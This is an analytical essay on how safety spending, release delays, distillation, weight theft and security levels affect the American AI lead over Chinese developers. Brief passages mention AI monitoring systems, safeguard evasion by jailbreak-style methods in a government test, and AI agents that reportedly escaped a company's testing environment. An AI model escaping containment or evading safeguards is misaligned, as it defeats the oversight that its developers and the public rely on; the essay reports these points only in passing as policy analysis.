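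In Gan's scenario for the second method, customers start with 45% of compute and safety with 5%. Shifting compute from customers could raise the safety share to nearly 15% before customers lost 11.5% of the value of their service over the period. They would get slower or fewer answers, but every new model would arrive on its original date. Applying the simple rule to a company's total safety compute can therefore overstate the loss of lead, although the company would still lose sales.

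### Calendar delays

Waiting works differently from diverting. A developer that stops for six weeks falls six weeks behind its own schedule, less whatever progress it makes in the meantime:

months lost = length of the delay × share of normal progress that stops.

If Anthropic keeps improving at half its usual rate during its six-week delay, through smaller experiments and further training of existing models, it loses three weeks of progress. Nobody outside the company knows the real fraction.

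At IFP's rate, a single six-week delay sets a company back as much as permanently diverting about a quarter of its compute, which is more than most diversions take. The comparison holds only for a single delay, because repeated delays add up. If the leading company lost six weeks every year, a follower seven months behind that kept to its own pace would catch up in about five years.

New chips can recover some of the lost time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path using one-eighth of its compute for research instead of half, and would stay exactly a year behind. If it went back to using half, by the same equations it would finish about five months late instead of 12.

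A pause also causes less delay if it comes early. Six weeks without any capability research at the start of Gan's period delay the end by only about two weeks, because research capacity is 2.8 times as large by the end and the developer makes up the missed work quickly. The same pause a month before the end delays it by almost the full six weeks. These figures assume that the chips arrive on schedule during the pause and that the developer can turn extra chips into extra speed. A developer waiting for engineers to secure a cluster gains nothing from extra chips until the engineers finish.

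These delays are all measured in months against a developer's own schedule. Its lead also depends on the follower's progress, part of which comes from copying the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

### Alexander's argument about China

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used this kind of arithmetic to argue that safety rules would not erase the United States' lead over China. He was discussing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. They would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, test models for catastrophic abilities such as hacking infrastructure, report dangerous results and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

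Alexander estimated the cost of the testing from the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He thought a large company might pay $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion or more to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% in all. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2% going to safety, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would be about 9.8 times its size.

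At IFP's rate a 2% diversion is worth three days. Alexander's own rate makes it three to six.

He also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten, with ten such rules instead of one or two, and concedes that this could change the outcome of a close race. If each rule raised the cost of training by 10%, ten of them would multiply it by 2.6. At IFP's rate, a leader on a fixed budget would then lose about four and a half months, well over half of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average.

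Alexander argues that other policies affect the lead far more than safety rules do. Drawing on IFP's projections for 2026, he reckoned that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. At IFP's rate, going from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by seven and a half months, about 80 times the loss he estimated from safety rules. He adds that safety rules could help the American side. Rules that make companies guard their data centres keep spies out as well as keeping AI in, and a modest rule now might prevent one made in panic after a disaster.

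Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these points but disputes the cost estimate. It argues that a compliance department slows down everyone who has to deal with it, so its budget understates how much it holds a company back. The essay gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, in the essay's view, slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Rules may also put off the young researchers AI companies most want to hire.

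This is a fair criticism of the thousandth, but Alexander had already multiplied that figure by ten to cover friction, and Strange Loop Canon gives no figure. At IFP's rate, the rules would shorten the lead by a month only if, with friction included, they used up 19% of the leader's compute or its equivalent, roughly ten to 20 times Alexander's estimate.

The argument is narrower than it may seem in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken voluntary measures that go well beyond the rules whose effect Alexander estimated, and six weeks is 14 times as long as three days. An argument about China also doesn't apply to rivalry between American companies. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead in September was equal to about seven weeks, and a 20% diversion would have used up more than half of it.

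### If revenue buys the next chips

In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the developer does. In practice, a company with a weaker AI model may earn less and buy fewer chips, which weakens its next model too and compounds the loss.

Suppose a diversion makes the leader's compute growth factor 10% lower than planned each year. The leader then has 90% of its planned compute after one year, 81% after two and 73% after three. At IFP's rate, the lost lead is half a month after one year, one month after two and one and a half months after three, whereas the simple rule would give only half a month even after three years.

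Taking chips from customers no longer looks free either, because a company with more demand for compute than it can meet loses sales with every chip it withdraws. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic says demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available.

How quickly this happens depends on contracts. According to the same filing, Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. One bad quarter therefore has little effect on how many chips arrive in the next, and a single six-week delay is unlikely to compound much this way. A permanent diversion could compound more, but the effect of Alexander's 2% would still be small. A new 2% shortfall every year would take more than ten years to add up to one month of lost lead.

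### If AI does the research

In Gan's model, the delay for a given full-speed arrival date is the same whether AI contributes a great deal to research or nothing. The model does include the fact that a developer that falls behind has weaker AI to help with its research, which might be expected to make it fall behind faster and faster. With the same compute, research is ten times as productive at the end of his period as at the start, but φ, which represents AI's contribution, drops out of the arrival formula.

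This is because the slower developer passes through the same sequence of models later, and each one speeds up its research as much as it did for the faster developer. At any moment the slower developer is working with a weaker model, but the 4.1 months already include that disadvantage.

AI research assistants could still increase the lost lead by raising ε. They run on chips, so research speed may come to depend more on compute and less on the number of human researchers. If ε were 1, so that halving research compute halved research speed, the same cut would shorten the lead by 5.4 months instead of 4.1.

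A developer can also keep its newest models out of research, as Anthropic plans to do for 14 days at a time. Gan's formula does not cover this case, because φ then depends on an older model. Gan simulates a much stricter version in which researchers may use only models that are 21 months old. In the simulation, the developer falls behind by up to a year, which is still less than the 21-month restriction.

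### If progress is accelerating

The lost months may not compound, but each can contain more progress than the last. The developer in Gan's model takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three to cover the second. The table follows two developers over the period he models, one at full speed and one with half the research share. I calculated the values from his equations, on the same scale of 0 to 1.

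| Month | Capability at full speed | Capability with half the research share | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 4.1 |

Between months 6 and 18, the delay doubles, while the gap in capability grows from 0.03 to 0.56. The pattern is the same for smaller cuts. A developer that diverts 10% of its research compute is only 0.6 months late at the end, but its capability is 0.84 on the day it would otherwise have reached 1. If its follower is on the full-speed path, seven months behind, the diversion has reduced the leader's lead by 9% in time and 22% in capability.

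This is the most serious objection, though the percentages depend on the spacing of Gan's scale, and nobody has measured capability in its units. The gap in research productivity is easier to interpret. In month 18, the full-speed developer's models make research ten times as productive as at the start, compared with about 2.8 times for the developer with half the research share.

Whether such a gap matters depends on what the leader can do before the follower closes it. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, argues that AI progress is speeding up and that a 12- to 24-month American lead by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". A reader of Strange Loop Canon argues instead that a company whose AI is a million times better may still be only a few months ahead, and that a rival whose AI improves itself faster could overtake it. The reader makes an exception for a leader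 that uses those months to shut others out, for example by buying up the chips. A gap of 0.6 months could decide the race if a leader can do that; otherwise, the follower reaches the same capability a little later and the leader loses some sales.

Alexander's conclusion holds even at the steepest point of Gan's curve, where a 2% cut in research compute leaves the developer at 0.96 on the day it would have reached 1.

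### Measured and assumed inputs

Few of the numbers in these calculations are measurements. Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He describes his results as a scenario, not an estimate.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| American developers' compute relative to Chinese ones' | 16 times | IFP's estimate |
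| Lead that this compute should give | 13 months | IFP's projection from past scaling |
| Average US lead over China on the index | 7 months | Measured by Epoch AI |
| Cost of proposed safety rules | 1–2% of training costs | Alexander's estimate, helped by conversations with AI company staff |
| Length of the period at full speed, T₀ | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Research share at full speed, x₀ | 50% | Assumed by Gan |
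| Response of research speed to compute, ε | 0.5 | Assumed by Gan |
| Time for compute to double | 6 months | Assumed by Gan |

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on two of Gan's assumptions. Gan reports that the company's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which matches his figure, though he calls it a fast case. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of that spending, less than the 45% he assumes. If research gets more than half of compute, moving 5% of the total out of research shortens the lead by less. For example, if research starts with 73% of compute, the lead shrinks by 0.4 months instead of 0.6.

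The result changes moderately with Gan's other inputs. Halving the research share shortens the lead by 4.9 months if compute doubles every nine months, 5.4 months if the period lasts 36 months at full speed, and 2.6 months if ε is 0.25.

How many months of lead a given amount of compute provides is less certain. The AI Futures Project estimates that America has five times China's compute but expects China to be only three to six months behind. Taken at face value, those figures imply that halving the leader's compute shortens its lead by 1.3 to 2.6 months, compared with 3.3 months at IFP's rate and up to 7.2 at Alexander's. The group explains the small gap partly by noting that each country's chips are split among many companies and uses, so a national total is a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can put into its next model. The forecast gap may also be smaller because followers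 copy, in which case it understates the effect of compute alone.

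## How rivals follow the leader, and what happens to them when it slows

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than one would expect from their supply of chips, and the usual explanation is that they copy the leader. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who keep up with far less effort by riding just behind the leader, where there is less wind. If the comparison is right, followers also slow down when the leader does, so a delay shortens the leader's lead by less than the length of the delay. How much less depends on what followers copy and how well they would do without it.

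### Distillation

A developer that distils a stronger model trains its own model on the stronger one's answers to a large number of questions. Its model picks up skills that the stronger one learned through reinforcement learning, without the developer paying for that training. American firms now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Many of a model's attempts fail during such training, and a developer that trains on the finished answers does not pay for the failed attempts. It can also choose questions that target particular skills, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

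The savings are largest on narrow tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines distilled models, in this case smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. To reach a given score, they needed at least a hundred times less pretraining compute than ordinary models on MATH, a mathematics test, and several times less on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is also several-fold across a broad range of abilities. Smaller distilled models scored lower. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

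DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. Matching a frontier model takes far more data. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months. China denies that its companies extract capabilities from American models, the Associated Press reports in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

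A follower can't start until it has access to the stronger model, which usually means waiting for the public release. Then it has to collect that model's answers, train on them and test the result. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* puts the time between an American release and its Chinese equivalents at roughly four to six months.

The number of messages is a poor measure of how much a follower gains from distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed very mixed, and notes that most distillation is a fairly harmless way to clean up existing data. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned. A model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings,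 so a follower that distils still has to build and pay for some of that.

### Methods, staff and second-hand data

Followers also learn from what leaders publish or accidentally reveal. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that o1 took, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

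Knowing that a method works saves a follower many failed experiments, but not all of them. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Leaders also read their followers' papers, so they get some benefit in return.

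A researcher hired from a leader can pass on what papers tend to leave out, such as which experiments failed. The follower gets this knowledge as soon as the recruit starts work, but nobody has estimated how much compute it saves. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. Chinese developers find such hires harder to make because they offer lower pay, but they may have less need for them. More than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis cited by TIME.

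Training data gets cheaper with time. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings that automatically score a model's attempts at a task, such as placing an order in a copy of an online shop. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical in which a follower pays a tenth of the original price. If the leader paid $50 million, the follower would have $45 million more for chips. Actual discounts are hard to find out.

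MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data. Its author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year. At that rate, a developer six months behind the leader needs less than a quarter of the leader's compute to match its capability. The estimate is based on models that companies trained, so it reflects both copying and the followers' own inventions.

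At the same rate, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could train the leader's current model in about 11 months. If the follower's compute quadrupled every year, it would take under eight months, which is close to America's average lead of seven months over China. The match may be a coincidence. Epoch AI cautions that relaxing the assumptions behind such estimates could change some of them by almost a factor of ten.

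### Theft

Stealing the weights saves the whole cost of training, and it is the only way a follower could catch up with the leader in a day, or even before the leader releases the model. The thief still needs chips to run the model and can't learn how to build the next one from the weights alone. But the thief could distil from the stolen model without a supplier noticing or cutting off access.

War on the Rocks distinguishes distillation as an ordinary training technique from a "distillation attack", in which a company uses deception, such as invented identities, to get access to a competitor's model. It argues that American laws on computer fraud and wire fraud cover such attacks.

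### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has also estimated that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that American compute should give. IFP derived the 13-month figure from training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. 80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is consistent with halving the lead, since four times the chips would cut the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, or from four doublings to two.

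The 13-month figure depends on the compute ratio. If the American compute advantage were only tenfold, distillation would have to account for about four months instead of 6.5.

The 6.5-month figure is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk says IFP calibrated it against scarce evidence, such as the R1 distillation experiments, in which the compute saving ranged from several-fold to a hundredfold or more depending on the test. "Several-fold" could mean threefold or eightfold, which at IFP's rate would be about five months or nearly ten.

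Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the gap that analysts observe. That match is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves no room for published methods, hired staff, cheaper data or Chinese inventions, which surely contribute something. ChinaTalk's author suspects that all the channels together save more than 6.5 months, and thinks the true gap is about two months wider than release dates suggest. If both claims are right, Chinese developers would be more than 15 months behind on their own, which is further than IFP's compute estimate implies.

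Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reaches a conclusion similar to IFP's. He told Hindustan Times that the gap, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues, less convincingly, that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently that a cycle of copying explains the pattern better than independent innovation does. The size of the gap is better evidence of copying than its steadiness, because the gap would also stay constant if both sides worked independently and their compute grew at the same rate.

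### Catching up and overtaking

Copying can bring a follower close to the leader, but to get ahead it has to do something the leader hasn't done. Epoch AI considers whether developers with a tenth of the frontier's compute could get ahead by inventing better methods. These developers have some reason to try, since DeepSeek has produced notable innovations under tight compute limits, and a small developer risks less money on an unusual training run than a large one does.

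Epoch AI still thinks the leaders probably have the advantage. Testing a new method often takes a lot of compute, and some inventions save more compute the larger the model is. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that relate performance to compute. To narrow the gap, an invention also has to help the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows such a gap severalfold without closing it, but does not rule out a breakthrough.

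Some Chinese executives have come to a similar view. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited by AI Under Heaven, he said that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and that it would be difficult to surpass the original. (The Information reported instead that he imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House.) AI Under Heaven compares the problem to the Soviet Union's attempts to copy American computer chips exactly, which kept the country permanently in second place.

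Catching up can still help a follower overtake the leader later, because a developer two months behind needs a much smaller breakthrough, or a much shorter pause by the leader, than one a year behind.

### Two ways to slow down by six months

ChinaTalk distinguishes between slowing AI development and delaying releases. Companies might develop AI more slowly because a rule limits their compute or their use of AI to automate research. Alternatively, they could develop it at full speed but hold each new model back for longer to test its safety. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead but stay ahead if development slows, and to keep or possibly widen its lead if only releases are delayed.

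A calculation with IFP's figures shows how this could happen. Suppose Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without copying, and copying always closes half the distance between that level and the best American model on sale. They would then be 6.5 months behind.

If all the leading American companies slow down until they are six months behind schedule, the level Chinese developers could reach without copying is seven months behind theirs instead of 13. Copying closes half of that gap, so the American lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.5. It falls by only three months because the Chinese developers have had weaker models to copy, which has put them three months behind schedule too.

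If the American companies keep developing at full speed but delay every release by six months, the followers are slowed by the same three months and the leaders aren't slowed at all. The lead measured by the companies' internal models grows from 6.5 months to 9.5. Customers see a lead of only 3.5 months, because the American models on sale are six months old.

The results depend on how much the followers rely on copying. The table shows the American lead in months, which starts at 6.5 in every case.

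| How the follower makes progress | Slower development: lead | Delayed release: lead inside the companies | Delayed release: lead among models on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Copying closes half the distance | 3.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| It always stays 6.5 months behind the best model on sale | 6.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 |

The second and fourth columns are identical, so an outsider comparing only the models on sale could not tell which policy the companies had followed.

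These leads apply once the followers run short of new models to learn from, which takes time. If copying takes six months, followers spend the first six months of any slowdown learning from models released before it. Suppose the American companies stop completely for six months and then return to normal speed. In the middle row, their lead falls to half a month by the end of the stop and takes another six months to recover to 3.5 months. If they stopped for seven months, the followers would catch up.

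A gradual slowdown is much safer for the leader. If the American companies worked at three-quarters of their normal speed, they would stay ahead for almost four years on the same assumptions, or a little over two years if their followers were independent.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (quoted by Qian) that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead. That is about right for a sudden stop, but too pessimistic for a gradual slowdown if copying matters as much as IFP thinks.

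The calculation also assumes that every leading company slows down. If Anthropic alone delays a model, Chinese developers can distil from OpenAI's and Google's models instead, so they lose little speed. Anthropic then loses ground to all its rivals, American and Chinese, by nearly the full length of the delay.

Delaying a model's release protects the lead but does less for safety. Companies get more time to prevent customers from misusing the model, but no extra time to learn to control it before they use it themselves. Capabilities grow as fast as before inside the companies, which is where the agents that escaped from OpenAI's testing environment in July were running.

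### How followers could keep going

The best reason to doubt this calculation is that Chinese developers may depend less on copying than IFP estimates. They run their own reinforcement learning, and AI Under Heaven says they lead the world in research on model efficiency. Big companies also have data from their own services. The blog Interconnected argues that independent start-ups distil because they lack such data, and that cutting off distillation would hurt the technology giants less. Anthropic has since accused one of those giants, Alibaba, of exchanging 151 million messages with Claude, so having such data may not stop a company from distilling. ByteDance will be a better test if it obeys its founder's ban on distillation. If its models then keep pace, the top row of the table will look more realistic.

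A long slowdown could also change what followers do. While American companies keep releasing good models, copying them is cheaper than original research. If the releases stopped, a company such as DeepSeek would have more reason to spend its compute on its own ideas, and American companies might find it harder to pull ahead of it again. It is unclear whether the Chinese government would push for this. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry, health care and other sectors, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). DeepSeek's founder, however, is betting on artificial general intelligence.

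Events in late 2026 provide a rough test of how much Chinese AI companies depend on American ones. American companies made their models harder to distil, and Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap between Chinese and American models, then three to six months, could grow to about nine, and that Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. A wider gap would fit IFP's estimate, but the two restrictions came so close together that it would be hard to say how much each contributed.

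#### Coding

Followers may be closest to the leader in coding, where slowing down would hurt the leader most. Since AI research is mostly coding, a follower that matched the leader there might then need less help from American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored about four points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, at less than a fifth of the cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

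Coding is also where Chinese developers appear to have copied most, ChinaTalk reports. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

The strength of Chinese models in coding is evidence both for and against the idea that followers slow down when the leader does. If that strength comes from copying, their progress should slow when there are no better American models to copy. But a developer can check code automatically by running it, so a follower can keep improving a coding model through its own reinforcement learning. Progress would probably continue for longer in coding than in fields where only a person can judge the answer.

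#### Customers

A leader that waits may lose customers even if it keeps its technical lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release in July. The Associated Press reported that by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. If those companies had delayed their releases by six months, Kimi K3 would have kept its place much longer.

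Chinese models are also cheap and popular. Seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, were Chinese, Tom's Hardware reports. But more usage doesn't necessarily mean more revenue. Closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, though that was about a year before the August ranking. OpenRouter's figures also leave out the many Claude customers who buy directly from Anthropic. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

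Customers who leave may come back. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed almost every month. When customers switch this often, a company that delays a model loses sales quickly, but it can win many of them back with a better one. The risk is greater if a Chinese company spends the extra income on chips, because the leader then loses some of its lead as well as sales.

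### Safety research that followers get free

Published safety research saves followers money too. If OpenAI describes how its monitoring system catches dangerous behaviour, another developer can build something similar without paying to try the designs that failed. It still has to pay to run the system, which at OpenAI's rate would add about 20% to the cost of the inference it monitors.

There seems to be no estimate of how much followers save this way, but IFP's exchange rate gives a sense of scale. Suppose a leader uses 5% of its compute for safety research and publishes everything. A follower that would otherwise have done the same work can put that 5% into capability research and gain about a week. It gains more if the safety research also improves its product, as work on reward hacking can.

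A follower saves more time if pacing moves a lot of compute into safety. IFP proposes that when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, companies should shift resources from it to safety research and to new uses of existing AI. If a leader moved 20% of its compute into safety research that a follower would otherwise have to do itself, publishing the results would save the follower about a month.

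A follower that never intended to do safety research saves nothing when someone else publishes it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic lobbies for tighter restrictions on Chinese developers and chose its examples accordingly, but it did not run the test itself. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, which may add to the problem.

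The leader's American rivals, which already pay for safety research, therefore probably save the most. Anthropic's published work can spare OpenAI and Google some of that expense. Both are only weeks behind or ahead of Anthropic, so saving even one week could matter.

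## What security spending costs and what it protects

Safety research takes a leader time, and publishing it speeds up followers. Guarding model weights and research secrets also takes time, but it slows down followers that rely on copying. A leader can therefore slow itself down by spending on security and still end up further ahead.

### The break-even rule

For any one follower,

change in lead = months the follower loses − months the leader loses.

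IFP estimates that Chinese developers gain 6.5 months from copying. If a security programme halved that gain but delayed an American leader by one month, the followers would lose 3.25 months and the lead would grow by 2.25 months. The table shows how this result changes with the length of the delay and the programme's effectiveness.

| Share of the copying gain removed | Months followers lose | Change in lead if the leader loses 1 month | Change in lead if the leader loses 3 months |
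|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | −0.35 | −2.35 |
| 25% | 1.6 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| 50% | 3.25 | +2.25 | +0.25 |
| 100% | 6.5 | +5.5 | +3.5 |

A security programme that causes a one-month delay must remove about 15% of the gain from copying to break even. If the delay is six weeks, as Anthropic's was, it must remove about 21%.

Security spending affects Anthropic's lead over each follower differently. OpenAI and Google presumably depend far less on copying Anthropic than Chinese developers do, so if Anthropic spends a month guarding its weights, it loses nearly a month of its lead over OpenAI and Google. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for an American national security programme for AI, Nevo warns that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other market leaders don't do the same.

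### RAND's five security levels

How much copying of model weights a security programme prevents depends on which attackers it can stop. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on the attackers each level should keep out. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The table adds the attackers' resources from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario.

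| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Up to $1 million, about 10 people and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Up to $10 million, about 100 people and a year |
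| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people and several years |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3 and again between SL4 and SL5, but only tenfold at the other two steps. RAND's levels first account for insiders at SL3, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company that has only reached SL2. It recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the strongest states, so even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection.

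These levels apply to weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines five matching levels for research secrets and describes these secrets as harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file, which a company can keep on a few servers and monitor for copying. But a better training method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and many researchers need to know it to do their jobs.

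Such methods are very valuable to a follower. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At IFP's rate, a follower that stole a year's worth of improvements it would otherwise have lacked entirely would gain almost five months. A developer that protects only its weights may therefore leave much of what followers copy unprotected.

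### How far developers have got

Developers do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, while others were much further behind. Dean's forecast, published a month earlier, put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for weights at the end of 2024 and Google possibly at SL3, partly because he assumed that around 1,000 employees could work with the weights, which made insiders hard to guard against. He expected the leading American companies to reach SL3 in 2026.

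The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that security still varied across the industry. Some developers had committed to protecting their model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, the attackers SL3 covers, while others had made no public security commitments.

Anthropic has since gone further with its restricted computing clusters. Mathur reports that it plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. RAND lists isolated storage of weights among its SL4 measures, but a developer reaches a level only by meeting all of its measures, and the public description of the clusters is too general to place them on the scale.

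Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed is also hard to interpret. It shows that the company searched thoroughly, but not how serious the flaws were or how many remain. Amodei said AI tools were uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry. If so, a developer that hasn't searched as hard probably has thousands of unfixed flaws, and attackers can use AI to look for them too.

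A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the leading American developers are around SL3 and have some SL4 protections for their most sensitive models. SL5 is probably years away. RAND judged it impossible in 2024, and Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier models while defending them against a top-priority attack by a highly capable state. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads and which includes security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the task force's first draft of the requirements.

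### What the higher levels cost

#### Money and preparation

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The estimate covers whole data centres, which developers would need in some form anyway, so the extra cost of making them secure should be smaller. Nevo wants the government to own the facilities and to build small prototypes first. The prototypes could run finished models but not pretrain new ones.

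Some security work takes years, however much a developer spends. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies can't add secure buildings or specialised hardware at short notice, and that chip suppliers need years to develop new security features. Their task force wants developers to prepare early enough that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Dean forecast that even a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to raise the protection of model weights from SL3 to SL5.

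Early preparation takes money but little research time. Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because companies can wait to use them until a model is dangerous or valuable enough to warrant them. In terms of the break-even rule, a developer that prepares early can postpone most of the months it loses to security until followers have more to gain from theft.

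#### Staff

Security teams have grown quickly. Anthropic's went from two part-time people to a few dozen within about two years, with plans to double it, according to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Restricting other employees' access to the weights may burden a company more than expanding its security team. Some of RAND's experts said weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number of people with access to as few as the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If Dean's figure of 1,000 people with access was about right, the cut would have excluded more than nine in ten of them. RAND suggests developers could avoid some of the disruption by letting researchers work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult.

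For the highest security levels, Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of employee vetting and a rule that two people must approve critical operations. They doubt that a private company alone can vet its staff well enough to stop a state. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a survey of experts, the top ten priorities included government intelligence on threats to AI companies and public–private investment in secure AI.

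#### Research speed

The lowest security levels hardly slow researchers down, since they are mostly good practice for any large technology company. According to RAND, companies have to give up significantly more productivity and convenience at SL4 than at lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research secrets to disrupt work more than protecting weights, because securing secrets at the top two levels could mean limiting remote work, travel and what staff may tell each other. Thiergart said in her talk that the strict division of information usual in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

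Isolation could also limit how much compute a developer can use for one model. The draft SL5 standard requires each protected area that holds weights to be in a single building, and it limits how much data may leave that area over a network. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. If a developer could then use only half as much compute for its main training run, it would lose 3.25 months at IFP's rate. Its followers would lose the same amount if the programme halved their gain from copying.

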